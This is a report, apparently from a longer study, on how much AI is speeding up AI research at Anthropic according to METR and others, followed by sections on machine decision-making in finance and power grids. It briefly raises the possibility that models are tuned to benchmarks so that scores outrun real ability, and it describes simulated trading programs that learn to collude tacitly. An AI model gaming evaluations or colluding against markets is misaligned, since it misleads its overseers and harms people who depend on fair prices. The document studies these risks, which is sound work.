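When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also lists the concern that Anthropic's training may have raised its test scores more than its models' real ability.

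METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. If progress has doubled and that guess is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

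According to METR, people still run the research, and AI cannot yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life." *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but this finding is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

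Anthropic's own estimates are similar. In a document published in August 2026, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. According to Mowshowitz, the document that Anthropic published with its model Opus 5.5 in late September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. These figures come from the same company and partly from the same kind of score, so they add little independent support. They do show that Anthropic interpreted its data in broadly the same way as METR, as evidence of an acceleration.

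The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps, and each relies on a separate assumption.

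**Software must make up for compute.** Cotra assumes that a model's capability is the product of its training compute and the quality of its software, so their growth rates add. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, or three times as much as before. If software had already contributed two-thirds of the progress, it would need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

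**Labour must make up for experiments.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, which economists would write as

S = L^½ · C^½

Here S is the pace of software progress, L is research labour and C is the compute available for experiments. If C grows no faster than before, tripling S takes nine times as much L, so a 2- to 3-fold increase in the pace of software progress corresponds to a 4- to 9-fold increase in research labour.

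**Labour must also make up for ideas becoming harder to find.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Anthropic has already been at that pace for months. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, but calls it very uncertain.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense means that each researcher could think, read, write and do everything else ten times faster, not that there are ten times as many researchers.

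The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to several of METR's numbers. It assumes that software and compute previously contributed equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration. It leaves out the correction for harder ideas.

| Overall progress, compared with the old pace | Software progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
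| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR either obtained each of the four starting figures or said the figure would not surprise it. If AI caused only 80 percent of a doubling, the 9 in the third row falls to just under 7.

The second assumption is also open to dispute. One of Whitfill and Wu's two calculations suggested that companies need staff and experiments in nearly fixed proportions. If so, faster researchers would mostly end up waiting for chips, and AI could hardly have doubled Anthropic's progress by speeding them up. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against that calculation, if AI did cause most of the acceleration.

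Cotra points out that the tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the polls little weight. Both estimates are loose, so their agreement adds only a little support.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. Whether it would compound depends on the value of *r*, which METR's assessment does not establish.

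### Code, workdays and productivity

Anthropic published its own measurements in June 2026. By May, its AI model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. For a rough estimate of the real gain, suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and that the two combine as labour and experiments do in Cotra's formula. If AI multiplied the code by eight and helped with nothing else, research output would be about 2.8 times what it was (the square root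 of eight).

AI also tends to write longer programs for the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase falls to about 4.4-fold, and the gain in research output falls to 2.1-fold. If hardly anyone needed half of the remaining code, the gain in research output falls to about 1.5-fold. On the other hand, this calculation leaves out AI's help with reading results and planning.

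Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of saved labour would exaggerate their value.

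OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday also doesn't translate directly into faster progress. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times the research labour of its human staff alone, and by Cotra's formula its software would improve about twice as fast. If software and compute had previously contributed equally to progress, OpenAI's overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast as before. Even that may be too high, because agents might spend many of those days on work that takes little effort to start and is easy to discard, and because adding workers helps an organisation less than making all its workers think faster.

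In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the claim would mean Anthropic gains as much from its AI as it would from having every technical employee work four times as fast without tiring. The article calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

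Readers have good reason to distrust such polls. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." Anthropic was using the survey to show that AI was not yet doing too much, so discounting surveys can weaken arguments that the risk is low as well as arguments that it is high.

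METR's 2025 trial is the best-known warning that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time. Experienced open-source developers were randomly assigned to do some tasks with AI and others without. They believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. Their tools are now far out of date, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps today. METR has since gathered newer data, discussed in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but trials like this have become harder to run. Many developers no longer want to take on tasks that they might have to do without AI, and those who still agree may be the ones it helps least.

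### Tests of research skill

Anthropic has also tested how well Claude does parts of a researcher's job. Claude does best when someone else has already set the goal.

Anthropic runs the same test on each new model. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of checks. Claude rewrites the program, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These gains depend on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against treating them as speed-ups of real training. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same program.

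A second experiment gave the agents much more freedom. Researchers wanted to know whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's score on its own, and the ceiling was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 percent and the ceiling 80, for example, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, recovered 97 percent.

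The agents ran for a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people would work in an ordinary week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, which is a serious limitation. The agents may have found a method that suited the experiment better than the question, as often happens in human research. Still, a company could afford to run many such projects at once.

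Deciding what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026, a difference of about 17 moments.

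Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, so the test made the models look better than they would in ordinary work. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If one research decision in five is a wrong turn, a model that scored 64 percent on those and 20 percent on the rest would beat the researcher in about 29 percent of all decisions, so it could be valuable for a second opinion but a poor replacement for the researcher.

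### Work that is hard to grade

Nearly all the measured acceleration comes from tasks whose results a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other abilities may not have sped up as much.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, after models had become too capable for many of the old ones. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In March 2024, the best Claude model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its successor could complete tasks that take 12 hours. When METR tested Mythos Preview,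 the result was near the upper limit of what its tasks could measure.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the additions. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing good tests is part of AI researchers' daily work, so the first result is directly relevant to how much of that work AI could take over.

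Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six recent models tasks from its own research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's main estimate uses a version of that index, so a model could improve on METR's measure without improving as much at this kind of work.

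Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes another experiment from summer 2026. Its designers gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents worked without seeing the papers, and the human authors graded the results. The agents could build and run experiments, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would answer the question. They also kept going when an approach had plainly failed. Salvaggio concludes that a closed loop of such agents would repeat itself because they have all had the same training.

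Favaro and Clark would answer that most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, rather than from brilliant choices. Claude is good at this trial and error. They estimate that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people did only that part, each could direct far more research than before.

Cotra's conclusion depends heavily on their estimate. If a fifth of a researcher's work were judgement that AI could not speed up, the researcher could go at most five times faster, even if AI did everything else instantly. Going ten times faster is possible only if such judgement is less than a tenth of the work, or if AI helps with judgement too. METR's and Epoch AI's tests suggest that AI's help with judgement is still limited. If so, either judgement is a small part of the work, as Favaro and Clark say, or AI has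 sped up Anthropic's researchers by less than Cotra thinks.

Companies could find out more by recording how employees spend their time. If AI has taken over nearly everything except judgement, researchers should spend most of their day deciding what to try and which results to believe. If they instead spend it waiting for training runs or repairing the AI's mistakes, the gain from AI is probably smaller than they report.

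### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's assessment that was not already public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying this was to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR could say where the gaps were and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a list of the kinds of evidence it could not describe. The list includes estimates of algorithmic progress and key measurements from the middle of the research process. An outsider would need these figures to work out whether better AI or something else caused the acceleration.

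METR disclosed several other limits. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and had no chance to do so.

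Salvaggio objects more broadly to evidence that companies supply about themselves. Tests can include only problems that suit a test format, and companies train their models on that kind of problem. Better scores therefore reflect real gains, but not necessarily in the other ways that self-improvement would require. Salvaggio also calls the assessment "commissioned by Anthropic" and describes METR as having close ties to the industry. "Commissioned" is misleading if it suggests payment. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no money, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

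Anthropic also had a financial interest in the result, because investors may pay more for a company whose product helps to build its successor. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* points out that nobody had audited the June figures and that they appeared days after the company filed to sell shares to the public. METR's assessment came out two weeks before those shares began trading.

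That interest could explain some generous figures, but not everything Anthropic did. The company's public statement in August was more cautious than its private one. Anthropic also had a reason to keep its estimate under 2, because it treats a doubling of progress as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed that threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot correct for bias just by lowering the company's numbers.

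Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. McCandlish added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. On the public evidence, progress on checkable tasks has probably sped up, by anything from a little to threefold, and AI is a likely cause. A regulator with the power to see the redacted figures could narrow that range considerably, as could a second assessment at another company.

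### What AI researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports on interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025, shortly before the acceleration that METR later measured. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI would develop from an assistant into something that could do AI research by itself, but disagreed about how soon this would happen and what would follow. University researchers were more doubtful about explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

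Company researchers see unreleased models and internal results, so their greater confidence may reflect better information. They also work among people who believe in the project, and many own shares in their companies, which could also make them more confident. It isn't possible to separate these explanations from the interviews alone. METR's access let it partly check the company researchers' view, and it moved towards that view after what it saw, at least on the speed of progress.

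Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep their most capable research systems for their own use. That would matter because, in METR's records, the models that made a lasting acceleration look likely were not available to the public. An observer who waited for each release would have noticed the change later or mistaken it for a single jump.

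## How far financial decisions have been handed to machines

The newest AI models decide very little in finance so far. But banks, brokers and exchanges handed many decisions to much simpler software years ago, and some of it acts too fast for anyone to approve what it does. Finance therefore has a long record of delegation going wrong, including two failures that US regulators later reconstructed in detail.

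### Rules, learned models and agents

Much trading software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares may use a program that sells a fixed fraction of the market's volume each minute until it has sold them all. The program can behave badly in a situation its author did not foresee, but an engineer can read the code afterwards and find out why.

A learned model gets its rule from past data. The most common type in British finance is gradient boosting, which made up 32 percent of the AI uses that firms listed in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). It combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. A lender might train such a model on old loans to estimate the chance that a new applicant will not repay. Staff can measure how much income or missed payments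 affected the score, but they cannot read the model's reasoning line by line.

A language-model agent could read a central bank's statement, conclude that interest rates will rise, and sell bonds. Nobody would have written a rule connecting the statement to the sale, and the same instructions might produce a different decision next time.

Statistics on "AI trading" often combine rule-based software with machine learning. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms based on machine learning account for 60 to 70 percent of share trading in the United States and other large markets. People quoted similar shares for all computer trading before machine learning was common, so the estimate probably includes a lot of rule-based software. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades,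 according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Both claims can be true if these firms don't let newer AI systems decide trades but still use older algorithms.

### What British firms report

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms in 2024. Of the firms' AI uses, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46 percent said they only partly understood their systems and 34 percent said they understood them completely. The lack of full understanding came largely from models bought from outside suppliers.

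The two regulators repeated the survey in 2026 and asked about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105 firms that answered in full:

- 80 percent had agents that supported human decisions.
- 46 percent had agents that could act within preset rules.
- 22 percent had agents that needed human approval only for certain actions.
- 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

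No more than 9 percent expected to use agents to trade, make payments or approve outcomes for customers, even within the next year.

The 2 percent figure in both surveys does not show that autonomy stayed the same, because it was a share of uses in 2024 and a share of firms in 2026. Neither figure measures how much money the systems handle, and one autonomous trading program could move more money than a hundred supervised assistants. The figures also rely on what firms reported about themselves.

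A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, gives a very different impression. It found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave the agents autonomy, CIO Dive reports. Much of the difference may come from how the surveys define autonomy. An agent that can refund £20 without asking is autonomous in a loose sense, but the British survey would probably count it as acting within preset rules.

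The British results are less reassuring about how well firms understand the systems they use. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the systems that firms considered most important, up from 35 percent two years earlier. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. A bank that doesn't understand its supplier's system can keep a person in charge of every loan and still be unable to tell whether the system is giving that person sound advice.

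### Where a person still decides

The table describes common practice, which varies between firms and countries.

| Decision | What makes it | When a person looks | Whether anyone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a trade | An algorithm, within limits set by staff | Afterwards, or when an alarm goes off | Rarely; exchanges cancel only obvious errors |
| Small consumer loan | Often a credit-scoring model | In borderline cases and appeals | A refusal can be; a loan already paid out is harder |
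| Fraud check on a payment | A learned model, in a fraction of a second | After an alert or a complaint | A block can be; money sent to a thief is often gone |
| Ordinary payment | The customer, with software carrying it out | Only if something fails | Depends on the payment system |
| Choosing investments | A manager, or the fixed rules of an index fund | Before large changes and at regular reviews | Only by trading again at the new price |

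Fraud checks are among the financial decisions most completely handed to machines, because shoppers will not wait at the till while an employee studies the transaction. Borrowers have more legal protection. In 2023 the European Union's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Borrowers can then invoke their right to have a person involved in the decision. This makes individual refusals easier to challenge, but it would not reveal that a model had scored thousands of borrowers slightly too high.

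Regular reviews may be too slow to oversee portfolios managed with AI. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. A committee that reviewed an AI-run fund every quarter would find that it had replaced its holdings about three times since the last meeting.

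Payments may change soonest. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that consumers' AI agents mostly recommend purchases, which people then pay for themselves. Technology companies are working to automate the payment as well. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything agents do.

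The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee thinks the most important financial functions still make only limited use of AI agents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee worries that agents could move deposits between banks faster than the banks or regulators could respond, even if every agent did what its owner wanted. People can already move deposits quickly with phones and computers. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed the next day.

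Even when a person has to approve a decision, the approval may be a weak safeguard. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and by mistake created an order for $444 billion. According to penalty notices that British regulators published in 2024, the trader overrode a pop-up containing 711 warnings, most of them visible only by scrolling down. Fixed automatic limits worked better than the trader's judgement and blocked part of the order, but an algorithm still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

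### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, worries about European government debt had already pushed American share prices down when, at 2:32 p.m., a large investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program had a target of selling at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes what followed.

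1. **Fast traders bought the contracts.** They use computers to buy and resell within seconds and rarely hold much for long. They soon held about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold.
2. **The same traders began to sell.** Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. With the program also selling, the price fell 3 percent in four minutes.
3. **They passed contracts back and forth.** In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program treated this volume as a sign of a busy market and sold faster.
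4. **Buyers disappeared.** Offers to buy E-Minis fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.
5. **The exchange paused trading.** At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped the E-Mini market for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

The third step created a feedback loop. If each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times, counting the original sale, it adds *m* contracts to the volume, and the program responds by selling another 0.09*m*. If *m* is 5, the program ends up selling about 1.8 times as much as other people's trading alone would have prompted (1/(1 − 0.45)). If *m* is above 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and selling grows until the order runs out. This is the same threshold as in Yudkowsky's reactor, where the reaction grows once *k* passes 1. These values of *m* are illustrative, but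 a harmless rule can become dangerous in this way when other machines respond to it.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically because prices were moving strangely, and staff had to decide whether to keep trading. Some orders were then filled at placeholder prices of a penny or $100,000 a share, which nobody had expected to be used. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

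The market recovered within minutes, but the regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation, and experts were still trying to explain the crash years later. CME, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the program accounted for less than 9 percent of the volume while it was running. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders on the day of the crash that he never meant to fill. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year, but researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed.

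### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had no comparable safeguard. The SEC's October 2013 order against Knight traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones and used a counter to track when the order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

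In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, so nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

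Customers' orders carrying the reused signal then started Power Peg on the eighth server. The program kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares it had bought or sold. Staff could see that something was wrong but didn't know why. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

Trading went on for about 45 minutes before Knight stopped the system. By then the system had turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions.

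People had written every line of Knight's software, and the cause of the failure was simple once they found it. Yet for most of an hour, Knight failed three of the four tests of governing: staff missed the early signs, their correction made the problem worse, and they had no procedure for deciding when to stop the system. Removing the latest version of a learned model might be just as risky, and there might be no forgotten line of code to explain the failure afterwards.

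### When many firms rely on the same model

Suppose each of ten funds has its own model, and each model produces a false sell signal on one day in a hundred. If the errors are independent, five or more funds will get a false signal on the same day about once in 40 million days. If all ten funds use the same model, they will all sell together on one day in a hundred. Real funds fall somewhere in between, because they add their own data and limits but also use the same news.

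In August 2007, several hedge funds that used computers to choose shares, following strategies designed by people, suffered sudden losses while the wider market was fairly calm. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one large fund had sold in a hurry and pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also held, which forced those funds to sell too.

Buying models from outside suppliers could make this kind of overlap more common. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the three most-used model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of the suppliers that firms named, up from 18 percent in 2022. The European Central Bank has warned that if many institutions rely on a few suppliers to allocate investments, supply and demand could be distorted across markets, as quoted in Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance*. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which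 coordinates financial regulators internationally, also listed similar trading behavior and dependence on a few suppliers among the main dangers of AI.

Firms that share a supplier can be disrupted at the same time even if they make different decisions. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world without involving any trading model. In the 2026 British survey, three companies accounted for 79 percent of firms' reported cloud and computing relationships.

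### An experiment with simulated investors

Anand and colleagues tested whether AI investors would cause a run on a mutual fund. Each simulated investor could keep its shares or redeem them for cash. If too many redeemed, the fund could fail and leave nothing for those who stayed. The experiment compared language models with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each choice and adjusts it after every result.

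The Q-learning investors all learned to redeem, even when the economy was strong and the fund could have survived, and this made all of them poorer. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose redeeming always pays $100, while staying pays $110 nineteen times out of twenty and nothing the other time. Staying is better on average, at $104.50. But if the program moves its score for a choice a tenth of the way towards each new result, one failure cuts the score for staying from 104.5 to about 94. Redeeming now has the higher score, so the program usually redeems and rarely gets the five good results in a row from staying that would bring that score back above 100.

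The language models never redeemed when the economy was strong. In middling conditions, where staying made sense only if others stayed, identical models with identical instructions made different guesses about one another and acted unpredictably. This counts against the idea that using the same model always leads to the same behavior. But when each model also received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, their beliefs converged and they acted together. Real investors also have private information, so the experiment does not rule out many language models redeeming at once.

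In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models traded an asset close to its underlying value and produced smaller bubbles than people tend to. Their strategies also varied less than people's. Markets of such traders might be calmer most of the time but have fewer participants willing to trade against the common view when it is wrong.

These were small artificial markets, and a real firm would limit how much its software could sell. In June 2026, several central banks were still running a larger simulation, the Bank for International Settlements' *Project Logos*, with language models as portfolio managers.

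### Programs that learn to collude

Machines can also damage a market without causing a crash. In a 2020 experiment, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices for competing sellers. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, though they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other responded with a cut of its own, which made undercutting unprofitable. Both then gradually returned to the high price.

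Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found similar behavior in simulated financial markets. Their trading programs learned to trade less aggressively on what they knew, which kept profits high and made prices less informative for everyone else. In some simulations, the programs punished rivals much as Calvano's had. In others, they held back without any threat of punishment because they had learned from bad experiences to avoid aggressive trading.

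Collusion between trading programs would be harder to notice than a crash. Investigators of human cartels look for messages and meetings, but these programs can collude without either. A regulator would have to show that prices were worse than they would have been with different software. The evidence comes mostly from simulations in which programs practise against the same rivals for a very long time, and real markets change more often. It therefore justifies examining trading data but doesn't prove that collusion is common.

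### What trading halts show about human control

The five-second pause in 2010 is good evidence that people can control machines they do not understand. Nobody at the exchange had to know about the selling program or diagnose the feedback loop. People had decided in advance which conditions were dangerous, and when those conditions appeared, a simple machine stopped the faster ones long enough for buyers to return.

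Such rules have to fit the danger, though. The wider American stock market also had circuit breakers in 2010, which halt trading after a large fall, but the lowest threshold was 10 percent. The Dow Jones index fell just over 9 percent, so they did not trigger. Regulators later cut the lowest threshold to 7 percent and added limits for individual shares. On 24 August 2015 those limits caused nearly 1,300 halts, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares.

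In January 2016, China began pausing stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closing the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the limit was reached. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule.

A kill switch stops a single firm or program. European rules now require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Doing so in the first minute would have saved Knight a great deal of money, but it would not have undone completed trades, so the company would still have had to sell shares it never wanted. A firm that switches off software managing a complicated set of investments also needs someone who can manage them by hand.

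Breeden has suggested that regulators may need a similar switch to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups. A market-wide switch would not require solving that problem, as long as the agents could trade only through exchanges that people can close.

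Pausing trading works only if people can wait. Most investors lose little if they cannot sell a share for five seconds or fifteen minutes, and the companies whose shares they hold keep operating. But stopping payments for a day would prevent shops from taking cards and employers from paying wages. If AI agents were draining a weak bank's deposits, a freeze might protect that bank but also convince customers of other banks to withdraw their money while they still could.

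## How far decisions in energy and industry have been handed to machines

Engineers gave the power grid's fastest decisions to automatic devices long before anyone used AI there, because a grid, unlike a stock exchange, cannot be paused while people find out what went wrong. Machine-learning models now produce forecasts and recommendations in grid control rooms, and in a few industrial plants they operate the valves.

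### How a grid stays in balance

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second because grids store little electricity. If power stations produce too little, their generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. If they produce too much, the frequency rises. Large swings in frequency can damage turbines.

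The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains how North American operators match electricity supply to demand. They schedule power stations, typically hour by hour, to meet the demand they expect. Within the hour, a program called automatic generation control adjusts output to match what customers use. If the frequency still falls too far, automatic relays cut off blocks of customers to protect the rest of the grid.

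Suppose a grid supplying 50,000 megawatts (MW) loses a 1,000 MW power station. With a typical amount of heavy spinning machinery to slow the change, the frequency would start to fall at about 0.15 hertz a second. If nothing reacted, it would reach 59.5 hertz, a common setting for the first relays, in a little over three seconds. An operator could not phone another power station in that time, so automatic governors have to respond first by raising the other generators' output.

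Operators also have to keep voltage within limits. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which sustains the electric and magnetic fields in equipment without doing useful work. Most generators have regulators that automatically control how much reactive power the generator supplies or absorbs. Other equipment supplies or absorbs reactive power when someone switches it on.

All of these devices follow fixed rules, and none of them has to learn anything.

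### Four steps of delegation

A machine can have more or less authority over physical equipment:

1. **It advises.** A person decides and acts.
2. **It acts after approval.** A person accepts or rejects each action.
3. **It acts within fixed limits.** People set the limits in advance and can switch it off.
4. **It acts freely.** No outside limit restricts what it does with the equipment.

This scale measures a machine's authority, regardless of how intelligent it is or how much equipment it controls. A relay that cuts off customers is at step 3 even though it contains no AI, and a system at that step might run two valves or a country's power stations.

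### Learned models in grid control rooms

The grid operators that have published details use machine-learning models mainly to advise. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes models that improve forecasts and give operators recommendations in real time. EPRI (April 2026), an American research institute for the power industry, presented a language-model tool that ranks control-room alarms and answers questions about them in plain English. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes a similar alarm tool from a US national laboratory.

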